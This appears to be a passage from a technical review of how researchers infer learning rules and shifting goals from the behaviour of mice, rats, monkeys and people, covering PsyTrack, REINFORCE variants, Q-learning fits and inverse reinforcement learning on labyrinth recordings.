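They compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's rewards an AI system should serve, and find that each one either allows unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One rule can be applied without deciding whether a person has learned or changed. It allows the system to act only if every reward function the person might come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, no action meets this condition, so the system does nothing.

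Even if experience forms some values, an observer can ask how much the result depends on the order of the experiences. Suppose one diner grows up eating curry and another eating fish, and later both eat plenty of each. If both end up preferring fish, it makes sense to say that they discovered something about fish, or about what people like. If each still prefers what they ate first, their early meals probably formed the preference. This test requires both diners to keep eating both dishes, because a learner who gives up on fish after two bad meals will also keep a preference that depends on where they started.

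## Inferring the learning rule of animals and people in training

Every method for inferring a learner's reward depends on an assumption about how it learns, and researchers can test that assumption on animals in training. A neuroscientist who trains a thirsty mouse with drops of sugar water decides which choices earn a drop, so they know the reward, or at least the part that comes from outside the mouse, and can try to work out the learning rule.

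### Decision weights that drift

Much of this work uses data from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that train mice on the same task. A striped pattern appears on the left or right side of a screen, with a contrast of up to 100%. The mouse gets a drop of water if it turns a wheel in the direction that moves the pattern to the center. An untrained mouse chooses the correct direction about half the time.

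The usual model of the mouse's choices is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁s))),

where s is the contrast, positive for patterns on the right and negative for patterns on the left. The stimulus weight w₁ measures how strongly the pattern affects the choice, and the bias w₀ is a general preference for the right. A mouse with w₀ = 0.5 and w₁ = 2 chooses right with probability 0.92 when a full-contrast pattern appears on the right, and 0.18 when it appears on the left. As the mouse learns the task, w₁ rises from near 0.

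Roy, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments*, describe PsyTrack, a method for estimating how such weights change during training. It assumes that every weight takes a small random step after each trial:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + nₜ,

where nₜ is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.03, a weight typically moves by about 0.95 over 1,000 trials. One choice reveals almost nothing about the weights, but they move so slowly that PsyTrack can combine evidence from neighboring trials. It finds the most probable path for all the weights and estimates σ from the data.

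Roy and colleagues used PsyTrack on data from mice, rats and people to estimate separately how fast the weights change between trials and between sessions. The model can include other influences on a choice. For example, *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* includes the subject's previous choice and the previous correct side.

Like the random-walk method that Hüyük and colleagues applied to liver transplants, PsyTrack tracks how behavior changes without explaining why.

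### Splitting each change into learning and noise

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, extended PsyTrack by adding a learning rule to the random steps:

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = vₜ + nₜ.

The learning part vₜ comes from REINFORCE, a policy-gradient rule that estimates the gradient from a single trial. For weight k it is

v_k = η_k r (1 − p) z x_k.

Here η_k is the learning rate for that weight, and r is 1 after a correct choice and 0 after an error. The probability of the choice the mouse made is p, and z is 1 if it chose right and −1 if it chose left. The input x_k is 1 for the bias and s for the stimulus weight. A reward makes the mouse more likely to repeat its choice in a similar situation, and this effect is larger when the choice was unlikely. The mouse learns nothing after an error.

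Another version replaces r with r − b_k, where b_k is a constant called the *baseline*. A positive baseline makes an error count as a negative reward, so the mouse learns to avoid it, while a negative baseline makes an error count as a small positive reward, so the mouse becomes more likely to repeat it.

Ashwood and colleagues also tried two rules related to REINFORCE. The *action-averaged* rule averages the changes REINFORCE would make after each possible choice, weighted by the mouse's choice probabilities. The *reward-agnostic* rule moves the weights toward the correct answer, whatever the mouse chose.

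Suppose a full-contrast pattern appears on the right and the mouse has w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 1, so it chooses correctly with probability 0.731. The table gives the change in the stimulus weight under each rule, with a learning rate of 1.

| Rule | After a correct choice | After an error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.269 | 0 | 0.197 |
| Baseline of 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.366 | 0.197 |
| Baseline of −0.5 | 0.403 | −0.366 | 0.197 |
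| Action-averaged | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Reward-agnostic | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |

A mouse with a negative baseline gets worse after every error but improves just as fast on average, because it gains more from its correct choices. An observer therefore can't distinguish the first four rules by the average improvement alone, and has to look at how the mouse reacts to individual outcomes.

### How much the rule explained

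Ashwood and colleagues fitted these rules to the first 6,000 trials of 13 mice. They compared a model with no learning, REINFORCE with one learning rate for both weights, REINFORCE with a separate rate for each weight, and a version with separate rates and baselines.

To measure how much of the change came from learning, they calculated what share of each weight change's squared length lay along the direction the rule predicted. For example, if the two weights change by 0.03 and 0.01 and the rule predicts equal changes, the share is 80%. The share averaged 30% for REINFORCE with one learning rate and 92% for REINFORCE with separate rates and baselines.

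These percentages are hard to interpret on their own. With two equally noisy weights, random changes would give an average share of 50%. A simulated mouse that followed REINFORCE with added noise had a share of 53%. The measure also relies on the fitted model, because a single choice provides little evidence about how the weights changed on that trial.

A standard comparison that penalizes extra parameters gives more direct evidence. The version with baselines was the best fit for more mice than any other rule, although the best rule varied considerably between animals.

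In every mouse, the fitted learning rate was higher for the bias than for the stimulus weight. The mice kept shifting their preference for one side while their sensitivity to the pattern rose slowly. With a single learning rate, the model attributed most of the changes in bias to noise. It fit better with separate rates, which suggests that a mouse does not simply follow the gradient of its expected reward.

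The researchers found a similar pattern in 19 rats that compared the loudness of two tones and poked their noses into a left or right port. REINFORCE again explained little of the change without baselines, but explained most of it in the majority of the rats when baselines were included.

Ashwood and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumed rule is wrong. They simulated learners with each of the four main models and fitted all four to each learner. Every fit recovered the path of the weights accurately, but the part of that path attributed to learning varied greatly between fits. When they compared the models with a penalty for extra parameters, they identified the right one each time, but a real animal's rule may not be among the candidates.

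### Mice that get worse after errors

The fitted baselines were often negative. In *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, Geadah and Pillow (2025) found the same in 31 mice followed for a median of 22 days. They modeled each mouse with separate weights for patterns on the left and right, each with its own learning rate and baseline.

They also checked the raw choices and found that mice earned less than usual on the trial after an error. This would follow from a negative baseline, but errors may also cluster when a mouse isn't paying attention. Another possibility is that mice tend to repeat their last choice whether or not it was right. Geadah and Pillow's model allows for this by including the previous choice as an influence, and the baselines were still negative.

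Most mice also learned one side faster than the other, with no overall preference for left or right. This matters for inferring rewards because, as Geadah and Pillow point out, an observer can't separate the learning rate from the reward using choices alone. Suppose a mouse's learning rate is 0.02 for patterns on the right and 0.01 for patterns on the left. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.01 for both would conclude that the mouse values water twice as much after a correct choice on the right.

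The same problem arises when an animal's learning rate changes during training. When Geadah and Pillow allowed for such changes, the overall rate tended to rise in mice that started with easy patterns and fall in mice that saw all contrasts from the start. An observer who assumed a constant rate would interpret these trends as changes in how much the mice valued water.

### Replacing the rule with a neural network

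These studies can only find rules of a form the researchers thought of in advance. Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, keep the same model of choice but let a neural network calculate the changes in the weights:

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = f(wₜ, xₜ, yₜ, rₜ),

where xₜ contains the inputs, yₜ is the choice and rₜ is the reward. They train the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A second version has a memory, so the change can also depend on earlier trials.

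In simulations, the network recovered REINFORCE from choices alone, and its error fell with more data. Only the version with memory could recover a simulated rule that depended on earlier trials.

Liu and colleagues then trained the networks on some of the laboratory's mice and predicted the choices of other mice. The table gives each model's total log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities it assigned to the actual choices. Values closer to zero are better.

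| Learning rule | Log-likelihood for new mice |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | −60,576 |
| Network without memory | −60,360 |
| Same network, with the previous trial as an influence on choice | −60,168 |
| Network with memory | −59,892 |

Using the network with memory, Liu and colleagues found that the weights changed more after a run of rewarded trials than after a run of unrewarded ones. They looked at runs of up to four trials, and the difference grew with the length of the run. A mouse may simply pay more attention during a run of rewards, and the researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't fully separate memory for past trials from other changes over time.

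With both networks, the researchers also found that the mice learned differently on the two sides and got worse after errors. When they did not allow negative baselines, the log-likelihood fell to −68,532. They caution that the apparent harm from errors might come from forgetting, a tendency to repeat choices, or a flaw in the model.

The best network improved on REINFORCE by only about 1%, so the simpler rule predicts a mouse's next choice nearly as well. But to infer a reward, an observer has to interpret the small changes between choices, and the rules differ on those changes. An observer who assumed REINFORCE would interpret the larger changes after a winning streak as evidence that the water had become more valuable.

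Several networks can also fit the same choices about equally well. When Liu and colleagues retrained the networks from different random starting points, the learned rules varied modestly, but the main patterns appeared each time.

The method needs so much data that Liu and colleagues had to pool data across mice. When they pooled data from simulated animals with different learning rules, the network inferred a rule in between, so a pooled rule may not describe any individual mouse. Mice can also differ greatly in how they learn. Liebana et al. (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, followed 30 mice as they learned a visual task and found that they took diverse but systematic paths from novice to expert.

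### Fitting learning models to people's choices

Experiments with people often use bandit tasks, with money or points as the reward. Researchers usually fit a Q-learning model with a learning rate η and a Boltzmann policy, where a lower β makes choices more random.

To fit the model, the researcher picks values for η and β and replays the person's record. For each choice, the model calculates the probability of the option the person chose, then uses the outcome to update its estimate for that option. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record, and the researcher searches for the values of η and β that maximize it.

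A fast learner who chooses fairly randomly can be hard to tell from a slow learner who chooses consistently. Suppose a person has two options and starts by estimating the value of each at 0, and one option pays 1 every time the person tries it. The table gives the probability of choosing that option again.

| Rewards so far | η = 0.5, β = 2 | η = 0.1, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.818 | 0.870 |
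| 3 | 0.852 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.881 | 0.999 |

After one reward, the estimate equals η, so the probability depends only on the product of η and β, which is 1 in both columns. The difference after two rewards is so small that measuring it to within half its size would take about 200 choices made in exactly that situation. Long runs of rewards separate the two people more clearly, but such runs are rare in experiments where the best option keeps changing.

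The size of the reward causes an even worse problem because no amount of data can separate it from β, as is also the case with an expert. An observer who assumed β = 2 for everyone would conclude that the person in the last column values the money five times as much as they really do.

### Patterns the standard models miss

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, replaced the standard learning models with neural networks that often had only one to four units. Each unit holds a number that changes after every trial, much like an estimate in Q-learning, but the network learns the update rule from data. Because the networks are so small, researchers can plot how each outcome changes their preferences.

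The researchers tested the networks on six tasks performed by mice, rats, monkeys and people. In the animal tasks, they compared the networks with more than 30 standard models. The networks predicted new choices better than any standard model that tracked the same number of changing quantities, although the improvement was sometimes modest.

Such a network needs 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to beat the standard models. The three human datasets had 918 to 1,961 participants each, but each person made only 150 to 200 choices. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's data, then trained a small network for each person to imitate the large network's predictions.

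One monkey chose between two options whose chances of a reward switched from time to time. In Q-learning, an option's estimated value falls toward zero when it gives no reward. In the network that best fitted this monkey's behavior, that value drifted toward the other option's value instead.

This difference could badly mislead an observer who assumes Q-learning. Suppose the monkey's estimates are 0.2 for option A and 0.8 for option B. It tries A, gets nothing, and its estimate for A moves a tenth of the way toward 0.8, reaching 0.26. An observer who assumes Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 would see that A had become more attractive and calculate a reward of

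0.2 + (0.26 − 0.2)/0.1 = 0.8.

The observer would conclude that getting nothing was worth 0.8 to the monkey.

In one task with three options, an outcome changed people's preferences for all three, not just the one they had chosen. In another task with four options, a reward sometimes lowered the value of options the person hadn't chosen. Adding such effects to the standard models improved the models' predictions, which suggests that the effects are not just artifacts of the networks.

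Other researchers have automated the search for readable models. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro, Tomasev and colleagues had a language model write short programs that predict a subject's choices, and an evolutionary algorithm used the language model to improve the programs over many rounds. The resulting programs predicted the choices of humans, rats and fruit flies in bandit tasks better than the best existing models. The researchers selected the final programs mostly for accuracy. A summary of the work, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal behavior?* (2025), describes a trade-off between accuracy and ease of interpretation.

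In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (2025), LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues searched for equations instead of programs. In standard Q-learning, a surprise twice as large changes the estimate twice as much, but the equations they found for people are nonlinear. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) introduces DataDIVER, a newer tool for discovering such models automatically.

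### Whether water or money is all that matters

All these studies assume that the subject values only the reward the experimenter provides. But *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes a version of the mouse task in which a wrong choice leads to a two-second timeout and half a second of white noise. A mouse may learn the task partly to avoid these.

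Suppose a drop of water is worth 1 to the mouse, the timeout and noise are worth −0.3, and the mouse follows REINFORCE with no baseline. A researcher who assumes rewards of 1 and 0 will find a learning rate 30% too high and a baseline of 0.23. These values fit the mouse's behavior perfectly, so the researcher cannot tell from its choices that the mouse dislikes the timeout.

By contrast, the negative baselines, taken literally, could mean that mice enjoy making errors. More likely, REINFORCE leaves out something about how mice learn, but ruling out the literal reading requires an assumption about what mice like.

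An experimenter could learn more by mixing large and small drops within a session. If the mouse's reactions to a large drop and an error differ by twice as much as its reactions to a small drop and an error, then the large drop's value is twice as far above an error's value as the small drop's is. The unknown learning rate and baseline cancel in this comparison, as long as they are the same for large drops, small drops and errors.

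Some mice preferred one side from the beginning, perhaps out of habit or because turning the wheel one way took less effort. People who tend to repeat their last choice may likewise do so out of habit or to avoid thinking. The players who overbid in Nisan and Noti's advertising auctions may have cared about winning as well as about coins.

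## Inferring goals that shift over time in animals

The studies of mice in training keep the reward fixed and let behavior change through learning. Other methods assume that the animal knows its environment and acts competently throughout, so any change in its behavior must come from a change in its reward. Researchers have tested most of these methods on the same recordings of mice in a maze.

### The labyrinth

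In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let 20 mice, one at a time, explore a dark maze for seven hours on their first night there. The maze had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. Ten of the mice had gone without water for up to 24 hours and could get it only from a port at one dead end, which gave a drop and then shut off for 90 seconds. The other ten had water in their cages, and the port gave them nothing. All the mice could return to their cages at any time.

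The thirsty mice learned quickly. Their first trips from the entrance to the port could take hundreds of steps, although the shortest route takes six. The rate of wrong turns fell by almost two thirds over about ten drops of water, and late in the night about 75% of the trips were perfect.

### Goals that fade in and out

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe the mouse's reward as a sum of *goal maps*, each of which gives a reward for every place in the maze:

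r_t(s) = α₁,t u₁(s) + … + α_K,t u_K(s).

Here u_k(s) is the reward of place s on map k, and α_k,t is the weight of that map at time t. The weights drift by small random steps, as in PsyTrack. Suppose a water map has a 1 at the port and a home map has a 1 at the entrance, with zeros elsewhere. If the water map's weight drifts from 3 to 1 while the home map's drifts from 1 to 3, the entrance replaces the port as the most rewarding place.

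At each moment, the modeled mouse follows a Boltzmann policy based on the soft Q-function for its current reward. The model therefore assumes that the mouse knows the whole maze and plans as if that reward will last.

To fit the model, the researchers start with random maps and weights. They adjust the maps to make the recorded moves more probable, then adjust the weights while penalizing sudden jumps, and repeat both steps. They choose the number of maps by how well the model predicts trips not used in the fitting.

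All trips share one set of weights, with time counted in seconds from the start of each trip, so the trips have to follow a similar course. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar trips by thirsty mice and 207 by the others. Each mouse made over a hundred trips, so the selection included at most about a fifth of those recorded. It also left out roughly the first 25 trips of each mouse, which suited the researchers because they were not studying learning.

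For the thirsty mice, using more than two maps barely improved predictions. One map was for water and the other for home. The weight on the water map started high and fell, and after about six seconds the entrance became more rewarding than the port. For the other mice, the maps were a home map and an "explore" map, which rewarded many places in the maze but not the entrance. In both groups, the model predicted the held-out trips far better than two methods that assume a fixed reward.

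The shift from water to home has been attributed to satiation and fatigue, but a simpler explanation is that the port had shut off. A single drop is unlikely to satisfy a mouse that has gone up to a day without water, and six seconds is hardly long enough to tire it. A mouse that always wants water would also leave if it knew that the port is empty after a drink. A fixed reward could represent this behavior if the state recorded whether the mouse had just drunk, but the fixed-reward methods in the comparison used only its location.

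The selected trips may not be typical either. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the mice went on exploring about 90% of the time after a drink.

### Switching between goals

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that a mouse has one goal at a time and switches abruptly between goals. Each goal has its own reward function, and the chance of switching depends only on the current goal.

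The fitting alternates between estimating how likely each goal is at every step and using those probabilities to re-estimate the rewards and the chances of switching. Suppose a mouse turns toward the port with probability 0.9 if it wants water and 0.2 if it is going home, and changes its goal with probability 0.1 between moves. If an observer is 95% sure that the mouse wants water and then sees it turn away from the port twice, the observer's confidence drops to 43% after the first turn and 9% after the second. The full method also uses later moves to estimate the goal at each step.

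On the labyrinth data, this model predicted held-out trips better than dynamic IRL. The researchers compared versions with one to four goals using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, and two goals scored best in both groups. Thirsty mice headed for the port or the entrance, while the others lingered in the maze or went back to the entrance. The lingering goal was more likely to end at the next step than to continue, so it would last less than two steps on average, which is very short for a goal.

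Zhu and colleagues take the better predictions as evidence that goals switch abruptly instead of fading. But the switching model may predict better because it can place the change at a different time in each trip. If one mouse turns for home after five seconds and another after eight, dynamic IRL has to fit both with the same weights, which will change gradually even if each mouse switched instantly.

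The switching model's rewards can also depend on the action, so they can fit almost any policy. Good predictions therefore support the idea that mice alternate between ways of moving through the maze, but they don't show that each way has its own reward.

### Goals that depend on the past

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced SWIRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. SWIRL adds two kinds of dependence on history. The chance of switching goals depends on where the mouse is, and the reward can depend on the mouse's previous location as well as its current one. They split the raw record of the thirsty mice into 238 segments of 500 steps, whereas the earlier studies had used selected trips of about 20 steps.

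Of the models tried, which had two to five goals, the one with three (water, home and exploring) fitted best. Under the exploring goal, a mouse already at the port got a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which makes sense for a port that has just shut off. Both kinds of history improved predictions on the held-out 20% of the data.

Rewards that depended on the last three or four places predicted behavior even better. Ke and colleagues suggest that a mouse may not know the whole maze and so relies on where it has just been. That explanation fits poorly with their assumption that the mice acted optimally. They justify the assumption by noting that mice learned the route from the entrance to the port within an hour, but a mouse can know that route without knowing the rest of the maze. One mouse began to take long, direct paths to the port from elsewhere only after 43 minutes inside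 the maze. Since the mice spent about half their time in the cage, this was probably well into the second hour.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network with a memory to determine when the goal changes, so events from long ago can contribute to a switch. On the 238 stretches, the model's average log-likelihood per move was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, so it typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL.

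| Number of goals | Held-out log-likelihood per move | Typical probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.760 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.646 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.587 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.546 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.521 | 59% |

Sheng and colleagues chose three goals because the gains shrink beyond three, the goals are easy to name, and SWIRL had used three. Held-out prediction alone would favor six or more.

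These scores may also be too high. As described, the network uses the mouse's move at each step to assign a goal to that step. If the held-out scores use those assignments, the goals contain some information about the moves the model is supposed to predict, and a model with more goals can use more of it. The comparison with SWIRL would then be unfair.

### How a learner can look like an animal with changing goals

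A model in which the reward changes over time can predict an animal's behavior better than one with a fixed reward, even if the animal's reward never changed. Suppose a mouse can turn left for water, which is always worth 2 to it, or right for nothing. It follows a Boltzmann policy with β = 1 but has to learn where the water is. Over three stages, its estimate of the value of turning left rises from 0 to 1 to 2, so its probability of turning left rises from 0.50 to 0.73 to 0.88.

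An observer who assumes that the mouse knows the maze will infer that water was worth 0, then 1, then 2 across the three stages. This changing reward predicts held-out choices from those stages better than the best fixed reward does, with an average log-likelihood of −0.55 versus −0.61. Testing on held-out choices can't reveal the mistake, because they reflect the same learning.

The real mice could mislead an observer in the same way. Rosenberg and colleagues counted a mouse as exploring whenever it was in the maze and not on a direct path to the port or the exit, so a thirsty mouse searching for water without knowing the way would have counted as exploring. Over the night, the thirsty mice's share of time spent exploring fell from 92% to 75%, as they made more direct runs to the port and the exit. An observer who assumed the mice knew the way from the start could conclude that their interest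 in water grew as they drank.

Dynamic IRL's labyrinth result is less open to this objection, because its weights change over seconds and its data exclude the early trips. SWIRL's data were not filtered this way, so some of the behavior it attributes to a goal of exploring may come from mice that wanted water but were lost.

Other maze experiments show how much behavior can change through learning alone. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* describes eight mice that learned what a reward cue meant before they ran through a series of four larger mazes. In each maze, they took fewer unnecessary steps as they gained experience. Since they already knew the cue, they were probably learning the layout. Modeling in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much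 of the learning in a labyrinth happens before the first reward.

Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, apply IRL to mice while they are learning. Their method allows rewards to switch or change gradually. They found that mice hunting crickets switched between a small set of objectives. For mice learning a labyrinth with cues, they inferred how the animals' internal rewards changed during learning. The models predicted held-out actions in both cases, but in the labyrinth the inferred reward of a place could rise simply because the mouse had learned what it led to.

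### The one comparison with a learning model

The alternatives in the labyrinth comparisons were random choice, a fixed reward with full knowledge of the maze, or another kind of changing reward. None of them modeled a mouse that learns the maze while its reward stays fixed.

Zhu and colleagues used a learning model, a version of Q-learning that includes forgetting, as a baseline in a different task. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing well, the water moved to the other spout. The researchers measured their own models' predictions against the baseline, and models with several goals predicted much better than a model with one. Two and three goals were both reasonable by the information criterion, and the researchers chose three with biological interpretation in mind.

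| Inferred goal | Typical behavior | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Repeats after water, switches after an error | 86% |
| Disengaged | Repeats after water, chooses at random after an error | 64% |
| Exploration | Switches whatever happened | 56% |

When the water moved, exploitation became less likely and the other two goals more likely. As the mouse's performance recovered, exploitation became the dominant goal again. A mouse that wanted water all along but had to learn which spout now gave it could go through the same phases. In this task the experimenters moved the water, so learning is a more natural explanation than a change in what the mice wanted.

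### Evidence from dopamine and thirst

Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to data from mice that wandered around an empty arena while a sensor tracked their dopamine. The correlation between dopamine and the inferred reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.48 across five goals. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.3 on data from the same experiment. The inferred rewards therefore have some connection to the brain's reward signals, but dopamine also plays a part in learning, so a correlation doesn't show whether the animal's values changed or its knowledge did.

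Thirst is better evidence because the experimenters controlled it. Dynamic IRL assigned a high reward to the port only for the thirsty mice. For the other mice, the port's reward was about average for the maze. The method had no information about which mice were thirsty, so its maps reflect a real difference between the groups.

However, the groups differed both in thirst and in what they could find at the port, which gave water only to the thirsty mice. A difference between groups also can't show that any one mouse's goal changed during a trip.

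Thirst made almost no difference to how the mice explored. Thirsty mice and mice that weren't thirsty both needed about 83 visits to dead ends to find half of them. Rosenberg and colleagues reproduced much of this behavior with a random walk that had four turning biases, such as a tendency to alternate between left and right, and no goal. The walk was 87% as efficient as the mice and explained 51% of the variation in how often the mice that weren't thirsty visited each dead end. It also visited the outer dead ends about twice as often as the inner ones. An IRL method would represent that pattern as a higher reward for the outer dead ends, so an "explore" map may partly reflect turning habits.

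A stronger test would change one mouse's thirst after it has learned the maze. If the mouse drinks its fill just before going back in, it still knows the route but should want the water less. If it then stops running to the port, and starts again without relearning once it is thirsty, its goal has changed. Moving the port while the mouse is still thirsty would instead change what it needs to know, but not its goal. The labyrinth recordings cover only one night per mouse and include neither test.
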